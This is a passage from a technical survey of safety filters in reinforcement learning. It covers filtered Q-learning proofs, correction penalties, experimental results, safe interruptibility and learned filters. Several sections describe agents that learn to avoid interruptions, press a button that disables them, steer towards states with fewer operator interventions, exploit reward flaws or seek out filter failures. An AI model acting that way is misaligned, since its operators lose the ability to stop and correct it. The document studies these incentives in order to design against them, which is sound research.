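$$\max_b Q_h(s',b) = \max\Big\{ \max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q_{\text{safe}}(s',b),\ \max_{b \notin A_{\text{safe}}(s')} \big[ Q_{\text{safe}}(s',\phi(s',b)) - h(s',b) \big] \Big\}$$

An unsafe proposal leads to a safe action and may incur a penalty, so its value can't exceed that of the best safe action. The outer maximum therefore equals $\max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q_{\text{safe}}(s',b)$, with no penalty in it. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation becomes

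$$r(s,\phi(s,a)) - h(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q_{\text{safe}}(s',b)\Big] = Q_{\text{safe}}(s,\phi(s,a)) - h(s,a)$$

which is $Q_h(s,a)$ again. For bounded penalties, the contraction argument shows that this is the only solution. For a safe proposal, $\phi(s,a) = a$ and $h = 0$, so $Q_h = Q_{\text{safe}}$.

The best safe policy is never penalized, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter. If the filter forbids some safe actions but leaves the actions it allows unchanged, the same proof applies to the best policy among those that use only allowed actions.

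*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) makes the same argument informally but adds that the penalty's weight still affects the learned behaviour in practice.

### When the penalty changes the policy

The proof assumes that the agent learns the values of a policy that can always propose the best safe action. An on-policy learner that keeps exploring doesn't satisfy this assumption. Suppose that in state B of the earlier example, the agent proposes slow 90% of the time and fast 10% of the time, and the penalty is 2. Both proposals give a reward of 1, but the penalty lowers the value of B from 1 to 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, and the value of going left in A from 0.9 to 0.72. If going right gave a reward of 0.8 rather than 5, the agent would choose right, although left is better once exploration stops.

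A similar shift occurs with continuous actions. Suppose that braking at rate $u$ is worth $7-u$, rates below 2.85 are unsafe, and the actor's standard deviation is fixed at 0.5. Without a penalty, the actor can lower its mean until the filter raises almost every proposal to 2.85, the best safe rate. With a penalty equal to the squared correction, the best mean is about 2.80. Many samples then exceed 2.85, so the car brakes at an average rate of 3.02. This excess braking disappears if the standard deviation shrinks to zero.

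An actor may also be unable to represent the best safe policy. The filter can make up for this limitation, but penalizing its corrections discourages the actor from relying on it. Suppose a deterministic actor must propose the same rate in two equally common states, where the value of executing rate $u$ is $-(u-1)^2$. All rates are safe in one state, but only rates of at least 2.85 are safe in the other. The best proposal is 1, because the filter raises it to 2.85 only in the restricted state. A squared penalty on the correction, with a weight of 1, moves the best proposal to 1.925. The executed rate in the restricted state is still 2.85, but the value in the unrestricted state falls by about 0.86.

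The form of the penalty matters too. For a deterministic actor with an exact critic, a constant penalty is flat outside the safe set and doesn't say which way to go. A squared penalty

$$h(s,a) = w\,\lVert a - \phi(s,a) \rVert^2$$

has a slope that leads towards the closest safe action. For the braking actor stuck at 1, that slope is 3.7 when $w = 1$. Markgraf and colleagues report from earlier work that agents with proportional penalties often outperform those with constant penalties or none.

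### Penalties outside the reward

When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty can't restore the direction that $M$ removes. The programmer can instead add the squared correction directly to the actor's loss. This per-sample loss acts on the proposal before it reaches the filter, so $M$ doesn't block it:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-Q(s,\phi(s,\mu_\theta(s))) + w\,\lVert \mu_\theta(s) - \phi(s,\mu_\theta(s)) \rVert^2\big]$$

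The added term includes only the correction in the current state, not those the action will cause later. It also shrinks to zero as the proposed action nears the boundary of the safe set, so it can bring an unsafe proposal to the boundary but not into the interior. For example, if the best braking rate is 4, the actor may settle on a rate of 2.85.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a closely related loss with PPO. This "anticipation loss" pulls proposed actions towards the filtered actions, and its gradient passes through the filter.

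Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the discounted sum of present and future penalties. Its learning target is

$$y_{\text{pen}} = w\,\lVert a - \phi(s,a) \rVert^2 + \gamma\, Q_{\text{pen}}(s',\mu_\theta(s'))$$

The penalty critic judges proposals, while the ordinary critic still judges executed actions. The actor follows the difference between their gradients:

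$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\,\big(M\,\nabla_u Q(s,u) - \nabla_a Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)\big)\big]$$

This has the same structure as a reward penalty with the filter treated as part of the environment, but the ordinary critic's targets contain no penalties. In an example with 50 gradient steps, the penalty critic moved the proposed action into the interior of the safe set, while the per-sample loss left it on the boundary.

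An exact penalty critic wouldn't necessarily carry the proposal across the boundary. Proposals that project to the same point lead to the same future, so they have equal future penalties, and the squared term has zero slope at the boundary. A neural network critic smooths over the change at the boundary, and this smoothing may be what carries the proposal across. The per-sample loss comes directly from the filter, so it isn't smoothed in this way.

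### Tests on four tasks

For the version of their paper published in March 2026, Markgraf and colleagues compared the designs on four simulated tasks:

- keeping a pendulum upright;
- stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane;
- steering a point-like robot around three obstacles to a goal;
- running a building's battery and heat pump at low cost while keeping the temperature near a set point.

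They used TD3, which has a deterministic actor, and A2C, which has a stochastic one. They trained each configuration seven times and tested each trained agent with ten random seeds. They tuned the general settings on unfiltered agents and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows TD3's mean returns, using the best of the four weights in each penalised case.

| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no penalty | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
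|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without penalties, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better than putting it in the policy on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge, which fits the prediction that aliasing affects the computed derivative more than it affects a learned critic. Both remedies improved the policy version on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on three tasks, and the per-sample loss did better on navigation, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. In statistical tests, at least one of the two remedies always matched or beat the reward penalty.

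The table somewhat favours the penalised methods because each had four chances to produce a good result. Returns also varied widely, with most standard deviations on navigation close to 20.

Overrides and returns did not always improve together. In the energy task, a reward penalty with a weight of 1 cut TD3's average number of overrides from 17.2 to 0, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, the unpenalised agent triggered almost no overrides in testing, yet a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. The exact optimum would not change in this way, so the loss must come from approximation or incomplete learning. One possible cause is the size of the penalty relative to the reward. The pendulum's actions range from −8 to 8, so a correction of 4 incurs a penalty of 32 at this weight, while rewards near the upright position are close to zero.

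A2C without penalties earned the same return in both designs, as the theory predicts. On the pendulum, a reward penalty at the best weight raised the return from −177 to −25, and the per-sample loss raised it to −7. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty raised it from −66 to −50. Every remedy made navigation worse. A reward penalty with a weight of 2 lowered the navigation return from −19 to −56 and raised overrides from 57 to 100 on average. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the conflict between reaching the goal and staying away from obstacles.

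The published tables of energy results list the same means and standard deviations for the per-sample loss under TD3 and A2C at all four weights. One set is almost certainly a copying error, so the value of −13.6 in the table above may belong to A2C.

Differentiating through the filter made TD3 training roughly 3.5 to 12.5 times slower. The slowdown was smallest for navigation, where the filter only has to find the closest point in a given set, and largest for the quadrotor and the energy system, where the filter has to check that a whole set of possible next states stays safe. Markgraf and colleagues therefore consider the unmodified algorithm, with the filter treated as part of the environment, a strong baseline. They recommend the improved policy version when its higher return justifies the extra computation.

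### Quadrotor flights with a correction penalty

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested penalties with PPO and a filter based on predictive control. They subtracted $\alpha$ times the squared correction from the reward, and started each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. They stored the proposed action with the reward and next state that followed the executed action, which is the correct combination for a stochastic actor.

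In simulation, a small quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following it exactly would have violated the limits. The highest possible return was 250. Each method had five training runs, and the trained agents flew from 100 safe starting points. The returns below exclude all penalties.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of the inputs, with filter |
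|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

A weight of 1 gave the highest return with the filter on, while larger weights made the flight smoother. The standard deviations were about 14, so the differences between the three smaller weights are not convincing. The return could be lower at a weight of 100 because an exploring on-policy agent gives up reward to avoid penalties, but this experiment can't separate that effect from slower learning.

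Agents trained with small weights depended heavily on the filter and flew badly without it. Those trained with weights of 10 or 100 earned about the same return with or without the filter. They still broke the constraints when it was off, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing it.

They also tested every combination of filtering, penalties and safe starting states. All three together gave the highest return and the fewest violations during training. With $\alpha = 1$, 0.22% of training steps violated a constraint, compared with 82.8% for the unfiltered, unpenalised agent. The remaining violations occurred because the filter's constraints were soft. Each training step took about five times as long, but the agent needed 40% as many steps to pass a return of 200.

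The real flights used a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor, with agents trained in a more detailed simulator. Each agent flew a horizontal figure-eight twice in 15 seconds and repeated the test five times with the filter on. The agent trained with the filter and $\alpha = 1$ averaged a return of 316.1 out of a possible 375, compared with 263.5 for the agent trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. An agent trained without the filter but with a penalty for violating constraints averaged 311.7, so the penalty alone produced most of the improvement.

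## Does the agent learn to take the filter into account?

All the corrections so far are meant to produce values that account for the filter. Some designers want values that ignore it, because their interventions are temporary or unrelated to the task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains while the robot is outside, and a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A robot that learns from these interruptions has more reason to stay inside, although the designer considers carrying boxes in more important than sorting them.

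Whether the agent learns to take the filter into account depends on which action the software records and which next action the learning target uses. The bias depends on the same two choices.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as an event in the environment. The function $I(s)$ gives the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, and $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is the policy that the agent must then follow. The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that a requested interruption takes effect at time $t$. With its own policy $\pi$, the agent therefore chooses action $a$ with probability

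$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and $\pi_{\text{int}}$, there is a sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which $\pi$ still becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task. This means that the return $\pi$ would earn without further interruptions, starting from the states the interrupted agent reaches, must approach the best possible return. In the long run, such an agent obeys almost every interruption but acts as if no more will come.

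An agent that maximises its return, interruptions included, doesn't always meet this definition. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the discount factor is 0.5, and the agent can stay in its first state and earn 0.9 per step or move to a second state and earn 1 per step. Interruptions in the second state force an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so the agent stays in the first state, where it isn't interrupted.

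### Why Q-learning qualifies and SARSA doesn't

Q-learning meets the definition if the software records the forced action as the agent's own. An interruption then works like exploration. It changes how often the agent updates each entry, but the table still converges to the unfiltered values $Q^*$.

SARSA's target contains the next action the agent actually takes, which may be forced. It therefore learns the value of its interrupted behaviour and, in the counterexample, learns to stay in the first state. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe SARSA, instead draws the target's next action from the agent's own policy, regardless of what the agent does next. They prove it is safely interruptible.

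The same modification would be a mistake if the filter were permanent, because it puts the proposed action into SARSA's target. In an earlier example, this gave "left" a value of 7.2 instead of 0.9.

### The exploration condition

Both proofs require the agent's own choices to become greedy, and the interrupted agent must still try every action in every state infinitely often. If interruptions always took effect, the agent might never try some actions, so $\theta_t$ has to stay below 1. One schedule that works sets, on the $n$-th visit to a state,

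$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the agent's own policy picks at random, and $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. If there are $m$ actions, each has a probability of at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\theta)}{m} = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}$$

These probabilities add up to infinity because the sum of $1/n$ does, so the agent never stops trying any action, though it may try some very rarely. Suppose there are four actions, $c = c' = 1$, every visit calls for an interruption, and neither the interruption policy nor the greedy policy ever picks one particular action. The agent then tries that action about 3.6 times on average in the first million visits.

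Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta$ could rise faster without losing convergence. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same compromise for several agents. Interruptions can't always take effect, but $\theta$ has to approach 1 because the agents should respond to them.

### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this framework to any mechanism that changes an agent's actions. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function $P_A(u \mid \pi, s)$ to the usual model. It gives the probability that the environment receives action $u$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. For a filter $\phi$, this is the total probability of all proposals that the filter turns into $u$:

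$$P_A(u \mid \pi, s) = \sum_{a:\ \phi(s,a)=u} \pi(a \mid s)$$

$P_A$ may also depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other states. The filtered MDP doesn't cover this case, because its outcomes depend only on the current state and proposed action.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions of SARSA. Virtual SARSA draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy, as Safe SARSA does. Empirical SARSA uses the next action the environment receives.

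We can compare the algorithms using the earlier example, in which going right earns 5 and going left leads to B, where fast earns 10 and slow earns 1. Suppose a supervisor replaces fast with slow 90% of the time. Proposing fast then earns 1.9 on average, so going left and proposing fast is worth 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71.

| Algorithm | Recorded action | Next action in the target | Value of left | Response to interventions |
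|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Executed | Best action in the table | 9 | Ignores them |
| Virtual SARSA | Executed | Drawn from the agent's own policy | 9 | Ignores them |
| Empirical SARSA | Executed | Executed | 1.71 | Accounts for later ones, ignores the current one |
| Q-learning on proposals | Proposed | Best action in the table | 1.71 | Accounts for them |
| Evolution strategies | None | None | No Q-values | Accounts for them |

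Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning on executed actions converges to $Q^*$ if the environment receives every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual SARSA also converges to $Q^*$ if it meets this condition and its policy becomes greedy. Both agents go left and propose fast, and earn 1.71 on average while the supervisor intervenes.

The Empirical SARSA agent goes right, because its value for left includes the likely replacement in B. If it ends up in B anyway, it still proposes fast, because its entry for fast is 10, which is the value of actually going fast and doesn't reflect how rarely the supervisor allows it. The critic in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* has a target of the same form, but the actor's loss adds a penalty that encourages proposals the filter doesn't need to change.

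Recording proposals makes Q-learning also account for the current intervention, as long as the intervention doesn't depend on the agent's policy in other states. Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and keep those with the highest total return. They use no information about individual actions, so they optimise the return the agent gets with the interventions in place.

Policy-gradient methods are harder to classify. Gros and colleagues' formula, which scores the proposal, follows the filtered return and so accounts for a fixed filter. It assumes that a given proposal has the same outcome whatever the policy's parameters are. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, in a setting where this assumption fails. The three actions had rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the mechanism favoured actions that the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of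 SARSA always chose the first action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, and evolution strategies averaged 0.55. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise description of REINFORCE to future work, and Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

### When Empirical SARSA has no limit, or two

The convergence theorem for Empirical SARSA assumes that a table exists whose greedy policy produces that same table. Langlois and Everitt give an example where no such table exists. The agent can take a reward of 2 and stop, or continue for a reward of 1. The supervisor intervenes only if the agent is certain to continue, and then forces an action worth −2. If the agent isn't certain to continue, continuing is worth at least 2.8, so a greedy agent always continues. But if it always continues, the supervisor intervenes, and with a discount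 factor of 0.9 continuing is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so a greedy agent stops.

The theorem also states that if such a table exists, it is unique, which seems too strong. Suppose that in state B, the supervisor executes an action worth 10 with the same probability that the agent's policy gives to going left in A, and otherwise an action worth 0. Going right is worth 5. Left is then worth 9 if the agent prefers left and 0 if it prefers right, so either preference is correct. The proof doesn't account for this because it uses the same distribution of next actions for both tables, although different tables can lead to different policies. This doesn't affect the results for Q-learning and Virtual SARSA, because their targets approach a maximum and the earlier contraction argument applies.

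### Simulations

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in an environment where the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, but gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. If the agent's policy would exploit the flaw in simulation, a supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

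Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 runs. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw. The supervisor aborts each real attempt, so their return averaged −2.6. Empirical SARSA chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, averaging 0.6. Doing the task properly would have averaged 1.8. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest return, 2.7, which did the task properly only in simulation, but they needed orders of magnitude more data. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual SARSA are still preferable here because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

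*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes two more tests. In the first, the agent's path to a goal crosses a cell where an interruption stops it half the time, and a longer path includes a button that disables the interruptions. The desired agent doesn't press the button. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to a reward of 50, but 90% of its later actions are then random. The desired agent takes this change in its behaviour into account and doesn't drink.

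Leike and colleagues first had to change the code of Rainbow, an extension of DQN, to record the executed action instead of the proposed one. They then found that Rainbow didn't use the button, while A2C did. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with a SARSA target avoided it.

In Langlois and Everitt's modified versions of these tests, Q-learning and Virtual SARSA left the button alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies pressed the button but avoided the whisky. The next action used in the target explains this difference better than Leike and colleagues' distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms, because Virtual SARSA is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. The evidence is not entirely clear, because Langlois and Everitt give both 10 million and 100 million training steps and both 10 and 15 runs for these tests, and individual Virtual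 SARSA runs switched between strategies in the button test.

### Why a hard filter is different

A hard filter violates the exploration condition for unsafe actions, so the proof that Q-learning ignores interventions doesn't apply. If the software records executed actions and takes the maximum over all actions, the value left converges to depends on the initial value of fast, as shown earlier. It converges to 0.9 if fast starts at 0, as if the agent accounted for the filter, and to 9 if fast starts at 10, as if the agent ignored it.

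A better learning rule wouldn't help. Two environments could be identical except that going fast earns 10 in one and −1,000 in the other. Behind a hard filter, the agent gets the same data in both, but the unfiltered value of left is 9 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a simulator or data recorded without the filter. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to continue an interrupted episode in simulation.

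Equally, an interruption scheme that meets the exploration condition can't guarantee safety, because the agent must still take the dangerous action infinitely often, even if the scheme is meant to prevent it. If one crash destroys the machine, even 3.6 times in a million visits is too often.

### Choosing which values to learn

If the filter is permanent, an agent whose values account for it gets the best safe return. In the example, that return is 5, compared with 0.9 for an agent that ignores the filter.

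If the interventions will stop, ignoring them may be worth the temporary loss. With the supervisor who replaces fast 90% of the time, an agent that ignores the interventions gets 1.71 per episode, 3.29 less than the 5 it would get by adapting. When the supervisor leaves, it immediately gets 9, while an agent that adapted keeps getting 5 until it learns that left has improved. The agent that ignores interventions therefore loses about as much in ten episodes with the supervisor as it gains in the next eight without. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which represents Langlois and Everitt's model as a causal graph, also notes that ignoring the override mechanism is generally suboptimal.

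Return may not be the only consideration when choosing an algorithm. Langlois and Everitt show that algorithms that account for later interventions can give the agent an incentive to steer towards states with fewer interventions. This is harmless when a permanent filter makes the agent go right instead of left, but it is a problem when the interventions come from an operator who needs to be able to stop the agent.

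Unfiltered values can also be dangerous. The reward in the example includes no penalty for accidents, so an agent that has learned these values goes fast as soon as the supervisor leaves. Unfiltered values are suitable only if the reward penalizes the harm, or if the action is harmless once the interventions end.

A machine may need both a permanent filter and an operator who can interrupt it. The software can apply the operator's override first, record the resulting action, and then pass that action through the filter. The override then counts as exploration and the filter as part of the environment. Q-learning converges to the filtered values, unaffected by the interruptions, if the software records every action in every state infinitely often. Meeting this condition doesn't require the machine to execute unsafe actions, because the software records actions before filtering them.

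None of these choices prepares an agent to work without a filter that was always on during training. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* tested this with three simulated robots and four obstacles. Without the filter, robots trained with SAC collided in 98.3% of episodes, and robots trained with implicit Q-learning on executed actions collided in 8.0%. Both rates fell to zero when the robots also learned to imitate the filter's outputs in artificial near-collision states, which they never had to enter during training. With 16 robots, imitation reduced the collision rate from 100% to 13.0% for SAC and from 100% to 7.0% for implicit Q-learning.

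## What happens when the filter is wrong or still being learned?

The convergence results for filtered Q-learning assume that the filter makes no mistakes and doesn't change. Many real filters, especially those learned from data, violate at least one of these assumptions. A filter may block safe actions, let unsafe ones through, or change while the agent is learning, and each of these affects the Q-values differently.

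### Lower values without bias

A filter that blocks safe actions can reduce the return, but Q-learning still converges to the correct values for that filter, as shown earlier. A drop in Q-values after someone adds a filter is therefore not evidence of bias.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, observed such a drop in a small test. The state $x$ is a whole number from 0 to 10, and the agent can lower it by 1, keep it or raise it by 1, subject to a random disturbance. The reward, $(x-5)/10$, increases with $x$, but the filter lowers the state whenever $x$ is above 5. Wang and colleagues treated this filter as part of the environment and left the Q-learning update unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-values at the starting state, $x=0$, converged to lower values with the filter than without it.

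We can check this by leaving out the disturbance. Without the filter, the best policy climbs to 10 and stays there, for a discounted return of 0.86. With the filter, the best policy climbs to 5 and then alternates between 5 and 6, for a discounted return of −1.03. Both values are correct because each equals the return the agent would get.

The alternation also shows a gap in the filter, which lets the agent move from 5 to 6 and intervenes only afterwards. If the aim is never to exceed 5, raising the state from 5 is unsafe, and an agent with correct Q-values does so whenever it can.

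### Unsafe actions that get through

Suppose the filter in the earlier example fails to replace fast with slow in 1% of cases. Proposing fast in B is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, while proposing slow is worth 1. These values are correct for the faulty filter, but an agent that learns them will prefer to propose fast. If it explores at random 10% of the time, it proposes fast on 95% of its visits to B, compared with 5% if it preferred slow, so unsafe actions become 19 times as common. An engineer who tests a filter on random proposals may underestimate how often it will fail with a trained agent.

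A penalty of more than 9 per accident would reverse the agent's preference, no matter how rarely the filter fails. But in many simulations, an accident just ends the episode. If rewards are positive, the agent loses future rewards and learns to avoid accidents. If every step has a negative reward, ending the episode early raises the return, so the agent may learn to seek out situations where the filter fails.

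The restricted update also has no maximum to use if an unsafe action leads to a state with no safe actions. The programmer has to choose a substitute, such as the value of the fallback action, and this choice affects the values of earlier actions.

Some filters deliberately accept a known risk. Wang and colleagues' method estimates the probability that the system stays safe over a long period, and restricts each action so that the expected probability doesn't fall below a chosen level. In one simulation with a tolerance of 0.1, the probability stayed close to 0.9.

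### Old data under a new filter

Suppose a filter lets the agent go fast in B until an engineer corrects the filter to replace fast with slow. The correct value of left falls from 9 to 0.9, so the agent should now go right for a reward of 5.

If the software stores proposals for reuse, its old records show a reward of 10 for proposing fast, but the same proposal now earns 1. With 900 old records and 100 new ones, each sampled equally often, the value of fast settles at 9.1 and the value of left at 8.19. The agent keeps going left and gets a return of 0.9.

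Executed actions don't become outdated in this way. Going fast in B still earns 10 whenever the environment receives that action. But any target for left that the software computed under the old filter is wrong, because fast is no longer available. The software has to recompute it with the new safe set.

The table may adapt slowly even when the new targets are correct. With a step size of $1/(n+1)$ on the $n$-th visit, each entry is roughly the average of all its past targets. After 1,000 updates towards 9, it takes about 976 updates towards 0.9 to bring the value of left below 5. With a constant step size of 0.1, it takes only seven updates, but a constant step size violates the condition that the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum.

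If the software records proposed actions, the stationarity condition for convergence fails. If it records executed actions, the environment is still stationary, but the restricted Bellman operator changes with the safe set, so there is no single Q-table to converge to.

A filter can also change without anyone retraining it. Wang and colleagues note that if their safety probability assumes a particular policy, that policy must not depend on the parameters being learned. Otherwise, improving the agent's policy would also change the filter.

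### Learning a filter with Q-learning

Engineers can learn a filter in much the same way as an agent learns a task, by replacing the task reward with a safety signal. Earlier methods trained a "safety critic" to predict the probability of future failure. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, instead designed a reward that makes the values of safe and doomed states differ in sign. We can write the resulting safety values as $F(s,a)$ to distinguish them from task values. Up to the first failure, the reward at time step $t$ is

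$$r_F = \begin{cases} \ell(s) & \text{if } s' \text{ is not a failure state} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)} & \text{if } s' \text{ is a failure state} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the distance from the failure states.

The penalty grows over time to cancel the discounting. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a crash is unavoidable in 20 steps. A fixed penalty of 10 contributes only −1.2 to the value of the current state. The rewards before the crash could add up to 8.8, so the state could have a value of 7.6. With the growing penalty, the crash contributes −10, so the value is at most 8.8 − 10 = −1.2.

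The filter passes a proposal if $F(s,a)$ exceeds a threshold, and otherwise executes the action with the highest safety value. Sue and colleagues prove that this rule keeps a safe system safe if the safety values are exact and the threshold is 0. Their proof assumes that the immediate reward is negative whenever the next state is doomed, but the reward is negative only if that state is already a failure. The theorem still holds for crashes within the episode's time limit, because the growing penalty outweighs the earlier rewards.

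The growing penalty also requires the state to include the time. Sue and colleagues list only two bending angles and their velocities as inputs for a soft robotic limb, so the same crash could get different penalties at different times, which breaks the Markov property.

In the main simulation, a car moving at constant speed had to reach a goal without entering a central disc. An unconstrained policy averaged a return of 46.4 but stayed safe in only 1.7% of episodes. The filtered policy stayed safe in every episode but averaged 7.1. Two other methods were also always safe, with returns of 2.8 and −2.1. Sue and colleagues chose the filter's threshold, 67.38, by testing several values. They found that higher thresholds improved safety but lowered returns. They don't report the number of failures during training.

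The task agent trained alongside the safety agent, but the filter acted only in testing. The task values therefore don't account for the filter and aren't guaranteed to be correct for filtered behaviour. Some of the lost return may come from this mismatch and some from the safety requirement itself, but the experiment can't separate the two. On the real limb, the filter kept the movement within 30 degrees despite a simulator error of about 15 degrees, but only with a very cautious threshold of 90.

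### Deep QP Safety Filter

A threshold filter switches abruptly between the agent's action and a fallback. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) learns a filter that makes smaller corrections by solving a quadratic program. The filter needs no model of the system, only measurements of a safety margin that must stay above zero.

The first network estimates the safety value $V(s)$, the smallest future margin under the best possible control. In the braking example, a car 12 metres from the wall that needs 10 metres to stop has a safety value of 2. The second network estimates how fast this value changes under each action. The filter executes the action $u$ closest to the proposal that satisfies

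$$\dot V(s,u) + \kappa V(s) \ge 0$$

where the user chooses $\kappa$. At 10 metres per second, braking at rate $u$ changes the car's safety value by $-10 + 2u$ metres per second. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the value may fall by at most 1 metre per second, so the car must brake at 4.5 or more. With $\kappa = 5$, it may coast. That is acceptable only if the filter checks again soon, because half a second of coasting makes the crash unavoidable.

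Kim and Kim discount the safety value at a rate $\lambda$ to make learning stable. They prove that the update for each network is a contraction with factor $e^{-\lambda\,\delta t}$, where $\delta t$ is the time between observations. Each proof holds the terms from the other network fixed, so the two theorems don't establish that both networks converge when they learn together. Kim and Kim also reduce $\lambda$ during training to approach the undiscounted value, which weakens the contraction. Halving an error takes 7 applications of the update at the start of training and about 6,900 by the end.

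On a simple system with position and velocity as its state, the learned functions closely matched the exact solution at four time intervals. Kim and Kim then combined the filter with PPO on a double pendulum, using two rewards, and on a one-legged hopping robot. They report substantially fewer failures during training than with the baselines, and returns that rose faster and higher, but they show these results only as curves. In a million calls to the trained filter, the quadratic program had no solution 0.23% of the time for the hopping robot and always had one for the other systems.

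The theorems cover only the safety values. Kim and Kim also don't say whether the filter was still learning while PPO trained. If it was, the task agent faced a nonstationary problem.

### Dyna-SAuR

A filter that learns by trial and error has to fail, or at least come close to failing. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) moves this trial and error into a learned model. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, trains seven networks to predict the next state and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. The filter must avoid both failures and regions where the model is too uncertain.

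A filter network outputs a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, and the filter projects forbidden proposals onto that boundary. For a cart whose force ranges from −1 to 1, the boundary might allow only forces of at least −0.5. The filter network receives a reward of 1 for each step in the safe and certain region and a penalty of 100 for leaving it, which ends the simulated run. A separate term in the training objective discourages forbidding too much.

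Dyna-SAuR repeats three stages:

1. Train the model on all transitions collected so far.
2. Train the filter in the model until its simulated runs stop getting longer.
3. Freeze the filter and train the task policy for 40,000 real steps, supplemented with simulated ones.

The new data enlarge the region where the model is certain, so the next filter can allow more actions. The task policy and its critics restart from scratch in each round. The software also empties the task buffers, which contain proposals, but keeps the executed transitions used to train the model. This matches the earlier example, where a new filter changed the outcome of a proposal but not the outcome of an executed action.

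Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten random seeds on two simulated tasks. A cart had to move a balanced pole to a goal near the end of its track, and a two-legged robot had to walk while staying within set limits on its height and tilt. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed on the cart task, and at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures than the baselines on both tasks. Among the safe methods, it had the highest return on the cart task. On the walking task, its return was similar to that of PPO-Lagrangian, which limits expected cost. An unfiltered model-based method had a higher return than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

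The failure counts exclude failures during the initial data collection, which ran without safety constraints for 30,000 steps on the cart and 4 million on the walker. The baselines got the same number of steps before counting began, so the comparison is fair, but building the filter took more failures than reported.

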